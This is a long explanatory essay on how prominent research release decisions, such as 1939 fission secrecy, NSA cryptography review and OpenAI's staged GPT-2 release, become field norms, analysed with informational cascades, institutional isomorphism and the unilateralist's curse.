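# How one high-profile release decision becomes a research field's norm

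## What is decided when research is published or withheld?

A release decision determines which parts of a piece of research become public, who gets them and when. Most of these decisions go unnoticed because the researchers simply publish. Occasionally the researchers, a journal, a company or a government withhold something for fear that others would misuse it, and a few of these decisions have shaped how whole fields behave. The best-known cases include the disputes over cryptography (the science of codes and ciphers) that began in the 1970s, the argument over two papers on H5N1 influenza in 2011 and 2012, and OpenAI's decision in 2019 to release its text-generating model GPT-2 in stages.

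A decision is a template when later actors copy or cite it in making their own. If enough of them do so, the field may end up with a release norm, a shared expectation about what people publish, to whom and when, which they can't break without losing some standing. The original decision also had a rationale, meaning the reason its makers gave and the facts that had to be true for that reason to apply. Copying the practice is easier than copying the rationale, because somebody has to check those facts again in the new case. Drift occurs when people continue a copied practice even though the original rationale no longer applies or another has replaced it.

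### Why publication is the default

Scientists publish so that others can check and build on their results, and to earn credit. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews to describe how this works in AI research. A research paper explains the idea. The code serves as a laboratory notebook that lets other groups rerun the experiment, and the trained model, a file that may hold billions of numbers, lets them confirm its reported performance. Researchers earn credit through conference papers, which universities and company labs look at when they hire and promote. Researchers cannot stop others from using their published ideas and can demand only a citation in return.

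Openness was never complete, though. Shevlane notes that Google and Facebook researchers used in-house datasets that they did not share. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, observe that few labs always publish a fully runnable system, often for practical and commercial reasons. A lab that already has a commercial motive to withhold a model gives up little by also citing safety, which makes it harder to tell from its stated reasons why it withheld the model.

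Biologists also start from a presumption in favor of publishing. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government, wrote that any restriction should be "the rare exception rather than the rule" in *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, a set of tools from its 2007 framework.

The exceptions mostly concern dual-use research, which is legitimate research whose results could also be used to do serious harm. Almost any advance can be made to fit that description, so WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) describes a narrower class, "dual-use research of concern", whose results someone could easily use to do harm with little or no modification. The term comes from biology, but WHO considers the principles applicable to other sciences. Voice-cloning software,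 for example, can help translate a recording, but it can also help a fraudster impersonate a relative on the telephone.

### The five parts of a release decision

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) divided decisions about publishing research into content, timing and distribution. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, used the same categories for AI. Tracing how others copy a decision also requires knowing the reason for it and who made it. That gives five parts: what is withheld, from whom, why, until when or on what condition, and who decides.

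Researchers who hold something back rarely withhold all of their work. Ovadya and Whittlestone list what can be shared or withheld as a runnable system, its source code, the training data, the trained model, the paper at varying levels of detail, and even the mention of harmful uses. Each helps different people. People with no technical skill can use ready-made software, whereas a paper without code helps only readers who could rebuild the system from a description.

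A restriction can apply to everyone or exempt selected people. NSABB's tools allow access on a "need to know" basis, but someone then has to define who qualifies and in what circumstances. NSABB conceded that most scientific journals do not consider limits on distribution, and thought such limits were more workable early in a project.

The reason for withholding research has to be more specific than "misuse". Fear of amateurs who run other people's programs for fun supports withholding the program but publishing the paper. Fear of a hostile state might support withholding both, or neither if the state can already do the work itself.

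NSABB wanted any delay to last until a "clearly defined and agreed-upon endpoint", such as a change in circumstances that lowers the risk. Ovadya and Whittlestone distinguish between a fixed end date, a periodic review (every two months, say), and a trigger such as another group's replication. A restriction with no stated end can continue after the reason for it is gone, without anyone deciding that it should.

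The decision-maker varies most of all and may be the authors, their employer, a journal or a government agency. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) acknowledges that no international standard exists for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use work, and that journals' checks are voluntary and uneven. In AI, the developer usually decides alone. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) finds that three earlier proposals on access to AI models all leave the choice with the developer, and proposes that regulators decide who gets which level of access. Whittlestone and Ovadya worry that, without established procedures, a lab can use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep its advances to itself.

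### The main options

Most decisions use one of the following options or combine several.

- Full publication: the authors publish everything that another group needs to check and repeat the work. For an AI model that includes the trained model as well as the paper and the code.
- Redaction: the authors publish their conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The dispute over the H5N1 papers turned on this option.
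- Prepublication review: the authors submit a manuscript to an outside body, often a government agency, before they publish it. Much depends on whether that body can forbid publication or only advise against it.
- Coordinated disclosure: whoever finds a flaw first tells those who can fix it, and tells the public later, after a fix or a deadline. People who study software security have long worked this way.
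- Staged release: a developer releases smaller or weaker versions of a model first and uses the interval to study their effects, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.
- Structured access: people use a model through a service that the developer controls, without receiving the model itself. The developer can set rules, watch how people use the model and cut them off.
- Restricted release: a developer gives a model only to selected or vetted organisations. Since structured access concerns how people reach a model and restricted release concerns who may have it, a developer can do both at once.
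- Open weights: a developer publishes the numerical parameters of a trained model, its weights, for anyone to download and run.

Only some of these choices are reversible. A developer can publish a withheld model later, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that nobody can revoke open weights. Once the weights are out, checks on users' identity and conduct fall to the platforms that distribute the model and the businesses that deploy it. Ovadya and Whittlestone call the one-way movement from withheld to open an "access ratchet". This is a reasonable argument for starting cautiously, but they also warn that restriction can concentrate power in a few research groups and alarm the public by making an advance look more threatening than it is.

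### Rights and duties over knowledge

Publishing or withholding research changes what people may demand of one another. Stephen Hilgartner, who spent years observing the Human Genome Project, uses the term knowledge-control regime for an arrangement that "allocates entitlements and burdens pertaining to knowledge". Examples include patents, military classification and therapist-patient confidentiality. Informal custom can establish such a regime, just as law can. A regime can also require openness. Under the Bermuda Principles, researchers on the genome project had to upload DNA sequences within 24 hours of generating them.

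Hilgartner analyzes these arrangements using ideas from the legal philosopher Wesley Hohfeld. If one scientist has a right to see the data behind a published experiment, the scientists who published it have a duty to hand them over. If a scientist is free to pass a result to trusted colleagues, nobody else has a right to prevent it. A lab that withholds a model in a field where researchers expect to receive it is therefore refusing to do what its colleagues regard as its duty. This is why such decisions can damage a lab's reputation even when no law obliges it to share anything.

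Shevlane applies the idea to AI research, where the established regimes gave risks to society no specific role. He studied three attempts between 2019 and 2021 to give them one. Each decision depended on some basis for control, such as being the only lab with the model, and on knowledge about risk, which the people in charge often had to produce as they went along. He found that they generally began with what they could control in practice, and then identified that as the source of the risk. His interviewees were not a random sample of AI researchers, but if he is right, the people who made even the first decision in a series may have chosen their reason to fit the controls they had.

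Shevlane also separates case-by-case decisions from blanket ones. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, classified its research wholesale, and officials began to weigh individual documents only after the war. The AI regimes he studied tried from the start to judge particular models, applications or papers. A blanket rule is much easier to copy, because nobody has to judge each case.

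### A test for drift

One can test for drift by asking whether those who copied the decision checked the facts its original reason depended on. Two such facts recur across fields. The first is that others cannot reproduce the result soon, because otherwise withholding it gains no time. The second is that something protective will happen in the time gained, because otherwise the delay only postpones the harm.

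*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. For attackers, the factors are whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could apply it. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. For defenders, the factors are how many people would work on a remedy, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it can be spread.

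Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw entirely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers could also well have found the flaw themselves. It therefore makes sense to tell the maker first and the public later. Other fields lack one or more of these conditions. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of offices and hotels, though he knew of no simple and fully effective remedy short of replacing the system. For some viruses, every attempt at a vaccine has failed. Shevlane and Dafoe found that the AI debate of 2019 nevertheless borrowed its concepts from software security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", and critics used arguments from the same field to defend prompt publication. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness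 probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in software. Habits of openness can also spread from one field to another.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, combines the two facts in a single condition. Suppose that a developer gives a model to selected defenders first and to everybody after a fixed window. The head start is useful only if the defenders put protection in place before the public release, and also before a capable adversary obtains an adequate substitute, whether by theft, from a rival's release or through its own work. Commey treats the waiting times as random, with a constant rate for each event. If defenders deploy at rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at rate λ and the window lasts for a time τ, the probability of a useful head start is

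μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 a year, so an adversary takes a little over a year on average. If the window is six months and defenders also need six months on average (μ = 2), the probability that they finish in time is about 52 per cent. Never releasing the model to the public raises it only to 68 per cent, because the adversary may still succeed before the defenders finish. Halving the defenders' average time while keeping the six-month window raises it to 74 per cent. The baseline rate is an assumption and the defenders' rates are illustrative, but the comparison suggests that in a real case the defenders' speed can matter more than how long the model is withheld.

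Withholding can also slow defenders. In Commey's baseline, ordinary defenders who were not selected need about 1.43 years to find a substitute, longer than adversaries need. That alone does not make open release the better policy, because it most benefits opportunists who have no other way to get the capability.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight AI models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. The gap may be much smaller for a particular dangerous capability. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons, and it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model. Anyone who withholds a model because of one capability therefore needs to know the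 gap for that capability.

A copied practice that fails the test may still be justified if the people who follow it have found a new and better reason for it. A norm can also help make the first fact true. A lab's delay lasts only as long as other capable groups refrain from publishing the same thing, and they are more likely to refrain if they share the norm. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish anyway. They say researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

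## Why would a field copy one prominent decision?

A group with a risky result can often see what a better-known laboratory did with a similar one. The group may copy that decision because it infers that the laboratory had good reasons, because others press it to, or because everyone in the field now does the same. The reason for copying affects how easily new evidence can change the practice.

### Copying as a reasonable inference

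*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how copying can spread among people who place no value on conformity. An informational cascade begins when someone who has seen what others did is better off doing the same, regardless of their own information. One of the paper's examples is a referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper under review. Since no referee judges perfectly, the earlier rejection is a reason to lean towards rejecting the paper again, and a third referee who hears of two rejections has a stronger reason to do so.

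The same reasoning applies to a release decision. Suppose that a result is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and that each group's private judgement of it is right 70 per cent of the time. A famous laboratory, which everyone thinks is right 85 per cent of the time, decides first and withholds. A second group then judges the result safe. By Bayes' rule, it should still put the probability of danger at

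(0.85 × 0.30) / (0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.70) ≈ 0.71.

The result is still more likely to be dangerous than safe, so the group withholds it. The group would have withheld it whether it judged the result safe or dangerous, so a third group learns nothing from that choice and faces the same calculation. Every group therefore follows the laboratory, and the field is wrong whenever the laboratory is, which is 15 per cent of the time.

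Copying is reasonable here. A group that relied on its own judgement would be wrong 30 per cent of the time. Even without a famous laboratory, equally accurate groups that watched one another would end up in a cascade, which would be wrong about 25 per cent of the time according to the formula that Bikhchandani and his co-authors derive. But the field loses what the other groups know. If fifteen groups voted according to their own judgement, the majority would be wrong only about 5 per cent of the time. In a cascade, fifteen groups that withhold provide no more evidence of danger than the first one did.

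A cascade is also fragile because it rests on little information. Suppose an independent test, right 75 per cent of the time, finds the result safe. A group whose own assessment agrees with the test should lower its estimate of danger to about 45 per cent and publish, while a group whose assessment disagrees should still withhold, so others can again learn from their choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this fragility with conformity that comes from sanctions, the practical benefits of doing what others do, or a wish to fit in. Those forces grow stronger as more people join. If a release norm survives good evidence against it, groups are probably following it for reasons other than inference.

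The cascade also depends on groups seeing one another's choices but not the judgements behind them. If the groups published their assessments, three independent findings of safety would outweigh the famous laboratory's finding of danger. This is a good reason to publish the evidence for a decision to withhold, as far as is safe.

The example makes two simplifications that matter for release decisions. First, it treats a harmful publication and a needless restriction as equally bad. A group that thinks a harmful publication is three times as bad should withhold whenever the probability of danger exceeds 25 per cent. If that group judged a result dangerous, it would still put the probability at 29 per cent after the famous laboratory had published, so it would withhold. Second, and more importantly, the example assumes that everyone is deciding about the same result. A group that copies the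 laboratory's treatment of a different result is relying on facts that may not hold for its own result, and drift can start this way.

### Pressure, imitation and professional training

Organisations also copy for reasons that have little to do with whether the first decision was right. In *The iron cage revisited* (1983), the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so alike. They found that, paradoxically, "rational actors make their organizations increasingly similar as they try to change them", and identified three ways this happens.

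Coercive pressure comes from political influence and the need to appear legitimate. A journal might start screening papers for misuse because a government has threatened to do so if it doesn't. The mimetic route is imitation under uncertainty. A laboratory that cannot tell how dangerous its model is adopts the policy of a laboratory it admires, as some did after OpenAI's decision in 2019. The normative route works through the professions, whose members learn similar standards and take them from one employer to the next. A security engineer who has always practised coordinated disclosure may well propose it on joining an AI company.

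Whether the reason for a decision spreads with the practice probably depends on how others come to adopt it. An organisation under pressure has to satisfy whoever is pressing it, and need not believe the reason. An imitator may pick up only the practice. Professional training can pass on the reason as well, though students may learn the practice simply as good conduct.

A copy can also be superficial. Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism diffusion and decoupling* describes the claim that organisations "decouple" their formal structure from their productive work. A company could set up a release committee like a rival's and go on releasing models as before. An announced policy is therefore weak evidence of a norm unless it changes what people release.

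Beckert (2010) notes that this research tradition concentrates on how institutions become alike and pays less attention to how they diverge. The three routes help explain why a release practice spread, but they are little help in estimating how many prominent decisions nobody copied.

### When people stop asking for reasons

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) study states and divide the life of a norm into three stages.

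A norm emerges when people known as norm entrepreneurs persuade others to adopt it, usually with an organisation behind them. The Geneva banker Henry Dunant, for example, helped to found what became the Red Cross after the battle of Solferino in 1859, and campaigned for armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. If enough states accept the norm, others follow in a "norm cascade", largely because of social pressure. They want to be seen as legitimate, to belong and to be well thought of. In an informational cascade, by contrast, people follow because they think the earlier actors knew something.

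The last stage is internalisation, when people take the norm for granted and comply almost automatically. Few people today debate whether women should vote, for example. Because nobody questions an internalised norm, it is powerful but also vulnerable to drift.

Women's suffrage shows how abruptly the pace can change. Twenty states adopted it between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms rarely tip before about a third of states have accepted them, but they admit that nobody has a theory of why tipping happens. There is no good reason to apply that fraction to a field with a handful of leading laboratories. They also argue, more usefully here, that some states are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. Britain and France, which both produced land mines, were critical to the campaign for a ban. For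 a norm of withholding, the critical actors are those able to produce the withheld result themselves.

Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that one can detect a norm before it becomes automatic by looking for people who feel obliged to justify breaking it. When the United States explained why it needed to keep land mines in Korea, it acknowledged that other states expected it to give them up. If a laboratory publishes a model and feels it must explain why that was safe, its field probably has some norm of caution. Many proposed norms never get that far, and Finnemore and Sikkink stress that completing a norm's life cycle is not inevitable.

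### Why a single publisher is enough

The ban on land mines spread even though the United States refused to join, and it could still protect people wherever other states followed it. A research result, however, stays secret only if every group that has it withholds it. If nine out of ten groups do so, the tenth can still make it public.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this causes trouble even when every group wants only the common good. Each group estimates whether release would do more good than harm, and releases if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors, as likely to be too high as too low. If release would in fact be harmful and each of N groups has an independent probability p of thinking otherwise, the probability that at least one releases is

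1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten groups each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to release, the chance that at least one does so is about 65 per cent. With twenty groups, it is 88 per cent. This can happen even if no group is reckless or biased, because the most optimistic group determines the outcome. The problem is worst when nobody can undo the action, as with most publications.

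The bias reverses when any one party can block an action, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. A journal that let any single reviewer stop a paper would probably suppress too much.

Copying can remove the unilateralist's curse, because groups that follow a leader no longer make independent errors. In the earlier example, ten groups are each right 70 per cent of the time. If a result is dangerous and each group acts on its own judgement, the probability that at least one publishes is about 97 per cent. If they all follow the famous laboratory, the probability falls to 15 per cent, which is the laboratory's own error rate. The drawback is that a safe result also stays secret 15 per cent of the time, when ten independent groups would almost certainly have published it.

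Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone make themselves less likely to do so. They can share their evidence, demand a larger expected benefit before acting, or defer to a group decision. American microbiologists deferred to a group decision in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 could agree on guidelines. Some years before Bostrom and colleagues published their paper, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen manuscripts especially open to misuse. That agreement had no legal force, but it may have helped simply because the journals kept to it.

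Bostrom and colleagues concede that a historical "backtest" of their principle of conformity might go against it, since dissidents and whistleblowers brought about much of what people now regard as progress. They answer that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures, and that earlier scholars may have been so deferential that some extra unilateral action was beneficial. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on their concession. The objection is strong against conformity as a general rule for science, but weaker for the narrow class of results where one mistaken publication could do great and permanent harm.

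### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

Physicists faced this problem in early 1939, when they learned that uranium nuclei could split, a process called fission. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard feared that Nazi Germany might use fission to build a bomb, so he tried to stop the leading laboratories from publishing further results. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed this attempt in *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

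Szilard first approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, who answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that a group in New York might soon propose withholding results, and promised to cable if it did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot's team concluded that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons, which might set off further fissions.

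The Columbia group had found the same thing and sent its papers to the *Physical Review*. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay them. When the French paper appeared, he thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that the exact number of neutrons was still unpublished, and that Joliot would have to change his mind if the Americans could read his results but he could not read theirs.

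Szilard and his friends then proposed a complete scheme to the French. Authors would submit papers to journals as usual to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers. Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, but Joliot's team refused.

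Weart gives several reasons for Joliot's refusal, drawn partly from the team's later recollections. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and that industrial nuclear power would come sooner. If others published first, the French would lose credit and perhaps the money for that work. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. A letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have persuaded them. The official American history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, says more simply that Joliot refused "apparently" because one American letter had already appeared in print. In Weart's account, which rests on fuller evidence, the attempt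 failed both because the French honestly judged the risk differently and because they risked losing credit and money.

Publication continued for about another year, though some authors voluntarily withheld papers. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a censorship committee for American scientific journals, and the National Research Council set one up that spring. Editors sent doubtful papers on fission to Breit, directly or through the committee's chairman. He usually circulated them to a small subcommittee, then told the editors whether to publish. The arrangement was voluntary, and the official history calls it "very successful in preventing publication".

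By 1940 the physicists had a different way of deciding whether to publish, though they were no better at judging danger than in 1939. Withholding papers in 1939 had required every laboratory in four countries to agree, and any one of them could break the agreement by publishing. In 1940 a paper had to pass through an American journal, and one subcommittee advised all the editors. A national scientific body also backed the proposal, and Europe was at war. The surviving accounts do not show which of these changes mattered most. The committee's record makes it look somewhat more effective than it was, because war work soon absorbed most American physicists and the committee then received almost no papers.

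The practice widened as it succeeded. Breit was mainly concerned with uranium, but the committee covered every field of possible military interest. TIME later reported "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, meant to keep even data of indirect military significance from the enemy. But when the names of prominent scientists disappeared from the international journals, Soviet physicists inferred that the United States had a bomb program.

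### Commercial motives and press attention

The unilateralist's curse assumes that everyone acts for the common good, so it leaves out the French concern about credit and funding. The simple cascade leaves out commercial motives too, so a group that sees the famous laboratory withhold a result can assume that the laboratory judged it dangerous. Suppose the laboratory has a commercial reason to withhold 30 per cent of the time, whatever the result, and otherwise follows its judgement. A group that sees it withhold but judges the result safe should then put the probability of danger at about 49 per cent and publish. A fairly modest commercial motive is enough to prevent the cascade if other groups know about it. If they do not, they will mistake a business decision for a warning and copy it.

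Suspicion of such motives can also discredit a sincere warning. In the mid-1930s, before anyone had discovered fission, Szilard patented his ideas about nuclear chain reactions and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. He was trying to control a danger, but Weart reports that British physicists suspected him of seeking money, which they considered incompatible with disinterested science.

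Press attention affects which decisions researchers see. The cascade model assumes that everyone observes every earlier choice, but in practice a dramatic refusal to publish makes news and routine publications do not. Researchers who know only about the refusals may overestimate how common withholding is and how widely it is supported. Finnemore and Sikkink partly account for this by saying that norms spread more easily from prominent states, but a laboratory can be prominent because reporters find it interesting, whether or not it is good at judging risk.

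Publicity can also defeat the purpose of withholding results. On 24 February 1939, while Szilard was trying to keep fission results quiet, an American news service ran a headline about a possible explosive chain reaction. The writer had talked to physicists at Columbia and picked up their excitement.

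## What did the fights over cryptography settle?

American physicists accepted the censorship of 1940 while Europe was at war. In the late 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted similar restraint from university cryptographers in peacetime, and had much more trouble getting it. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, and until then it had kept most American knowledge of ciphers to itself.

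It lost that position in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles of public-key cryptography. Their method lets two people communicate secretly over a tapped line without agreeing on a secret key beforehand, and internet commerce now depends on it. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), citing a declassified internal history, reports that the NSA regarded the technique as classified but accepted that the two men had used no secret material.

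The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) describes two fears at the NSA. Foreign governments might learn from published research that their ciphers were weak and adopt better ones, and the United States would then lose intelligence. Researchers might also publish principles that the government used in its own cipher machines. According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), some machines still in service dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was working on equipment meant to last until 2030.

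### The 1977 letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to warn the institute, which had published Hellman's papers, that it and its authors might be breaking the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. These regulations require a State Department licence to export weapons or related technical data. The IEEE was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University with several papers on cryptography. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. Bobby Inman, who became the agency's director that summer, denied that it had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

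A lecture in New York State could count as an export because the regulations covered information disclosed orally or visually, and foreigners might be in the audience. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, found it hard to say what the broad definition of technical data left out. One federal appeals court observed that the definition could include the basic principles of the diesel engine, since military trucks were on the list of controlled weapons. A wilful violation carried a fine of up to $100,000 and up to two years in prison.

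Hellman asked the NSA which topics he should avoid, but its staff would not tell him. He later asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he could go on publishing. In his memo, which Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, Hellman conceded that secrecy about ciphers had been very valuable in the Second World War. But he argued that businesses now needed ciphers too, and that weak commercial ones also threatened national security.

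Schwartz concluded that publication was legal, though he noted that at least one person disagreed. As Hellman remembered it, Schwartz said Stanford would defend Hellman but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. He advised against letting two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers, because Stanford would find it harder to justify paying their legal bills and a long court case would hurt them more. The students at first wanted to speak anyway. After talking to their families, they stood on stage while Hellman spoke for them, and the government took no action.

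The law remained untested, but other researchers could see that the Stanford group had ignored the threat and come to no harm. Many people already wanted to read cryptography research. That August, *Scientific American* described RSA, a public-key cipher from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and 7,000 readers requested the technical report.

In May 1978 the Justice Department privately advised the White House that Meyer's reading of the regulations would not hold up in court. Its lawyers thought the regulations, where they applied to the cryptographic ideas of private scientists, were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before publication. They added that a requirement to submit papers for review might be constitutional if it had precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. Inman disagreed with the opinion, which did not bind his agency.

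### The secrecy order on Davida's invention

The government had stronger legal powers over inventors who applied for patents. In October 1977 a foundation connected with the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If he described its principles to anyone but federal agents, he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office did not tell him why, how long the order would last or how he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell.

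The inventors protested and the newspapers took up both cases. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October. Inman, whose agency, the NSA, had requested both orders, blamed them on too little attention to how officials applied the law, and set up a board of senior staff to approve future requests. The House committee called the Davida order unjustified and would not excuse it as a "well-meaning mid-level blunder", but it welcomed the NSA's review of its older orders. The agency had dropped 62 in a single year and had seven left, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

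Publicity forced these withdrawals, since no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. The Act also gave inventors a perverse incentive to publish without applying for a patent. They gave up ownership by doing so, but they avoided the risk of a secrecy order and remained free to speak.

### Voluntary review by the NSA

The NSA also tried to influence who paid for research. In April 1977 two of its officials told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American university research, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over cryptographic work. The NSF's lawyers had looked into a similar claim in 1975 and found no basis for it. The foundation agreed to send the NSA research proposals for comment, but its program officer, Fred Weingarten, said he would not reject a proposal on the NSA's advice unless the agency gave reasons.

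In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's inventors, that it would not fund parts of his proposal, which the NSA wanted to fund itself. Adleman said he would not take the NSA's money, partly because he feared it might classify his results. The NSF approved his grant that December, on condition that he let the foundation review any results that might need classification and wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing. MIT thought the condition unnecessary, since it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment, and it negotiated different wording for Adleman's colleague Ronald Rivest.

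Inman meanwhile sought a law to restrict cryptographic research, similar to the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it. The NSA's internal history describes his bill as "dead on arrival". At his request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, then set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They did not seek security clearances, so they could not examine the evidence for the agency's fears. They therefore accepted as a working hypothesis that some restraint was needed.

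The group rejected compulsory review and in 1981 proposed that the NSA invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would promptly return each manuscript with any changes, cuts or delays it wanted, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or follow the NSA's advice.

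Davida was the group's only dissenting member. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also worried that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA could cite the group's report as support for government controls.

By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the process. The NSA thought that two had implications for national security, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with the outcomes. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987), written for Congress, gives a later count. The NSA challenged nine of about 200 papers submitted by 1984. Their authors modified six of the nine and withdrew the other three.

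Pierce nevertheless judged that the scheme had failed, quoting a book's verdict that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. But the book was published in 1982, when the scheme had barely begun. Wallerstein put the whole field's output at fewer than 100 papers a year, so 200 submissions in about three years suggest that many researchers took part. They didn't necessarily agree with the NSA, as some papers probably arrived through routines like MIT's.

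Accounts conflict on how the scheme faded. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) described it as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent lasting harm to research. Inman recalled that it operated for about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Both could be right if the procedure formally remained in effect after most authors had stopped using it.

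The NSA had never been fully satisfied with the voluntary scheme. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough would slip through, and that the manuscript would already be with a journal by the time the agency objected. The low rate of challenges does not settle this worry, because the NSA saw only the papers that researchers chose to send. Wallerstein also warned against assuming that other fields could copy the plan. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and a single agency that understood their work and rarely objected to it.

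### The rule for fundamental research

Officials also used export controls in other fields. In February 1980 they used them to keep Soviet scientists away from a conference on computer memory. In August 1982 the Defense Department forced the withdrawal of about 100 unclassified papers from an optical engineering meeting in San Diego.

The National Academy of Sciences responded by forming a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. Its 1982 report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, concluded that a policy of security through secrecy would eventually weaken American technology and, as a result, American security. The panel recommended writing restrictions into research contracts for the few unclassified areas that could not be completely open.

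President Reagan went further in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It said that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control over federally funded research at universities and laboratories, agencies were to use classification. They had to decide whether a project needed it before they awarded the money. Scientists would therefore know from the start whether their work was secret, rather than finding out when a paper was about to be published.

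However, the directive made an exception for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. statutes". Those statutes included the export control laws, which had caused much of the dispute. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the directive therefore failed to resolve the dispute.

### Export controls on encryption

Diffie and Landau (2000) argue in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the government then concentrated on the sale of products, which it could still control. The State Department treated almost all cryptography as a munition. A seller of a munition needed a separate licence for each customer, and the law did not require officials to consider whether that customer could buy the same thing elsewhere. The Commerce Department, which controlled goods with both civilian and military uses, did have to consider foreign supply.

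In 1992 the NSA agreed to faster approval for software with keys of no more than 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. A personal computer of the time could try every 40-bit key in about a month. It would have needed about 5,500 years to try every 56-bit key of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's published cipher for unclassified data.

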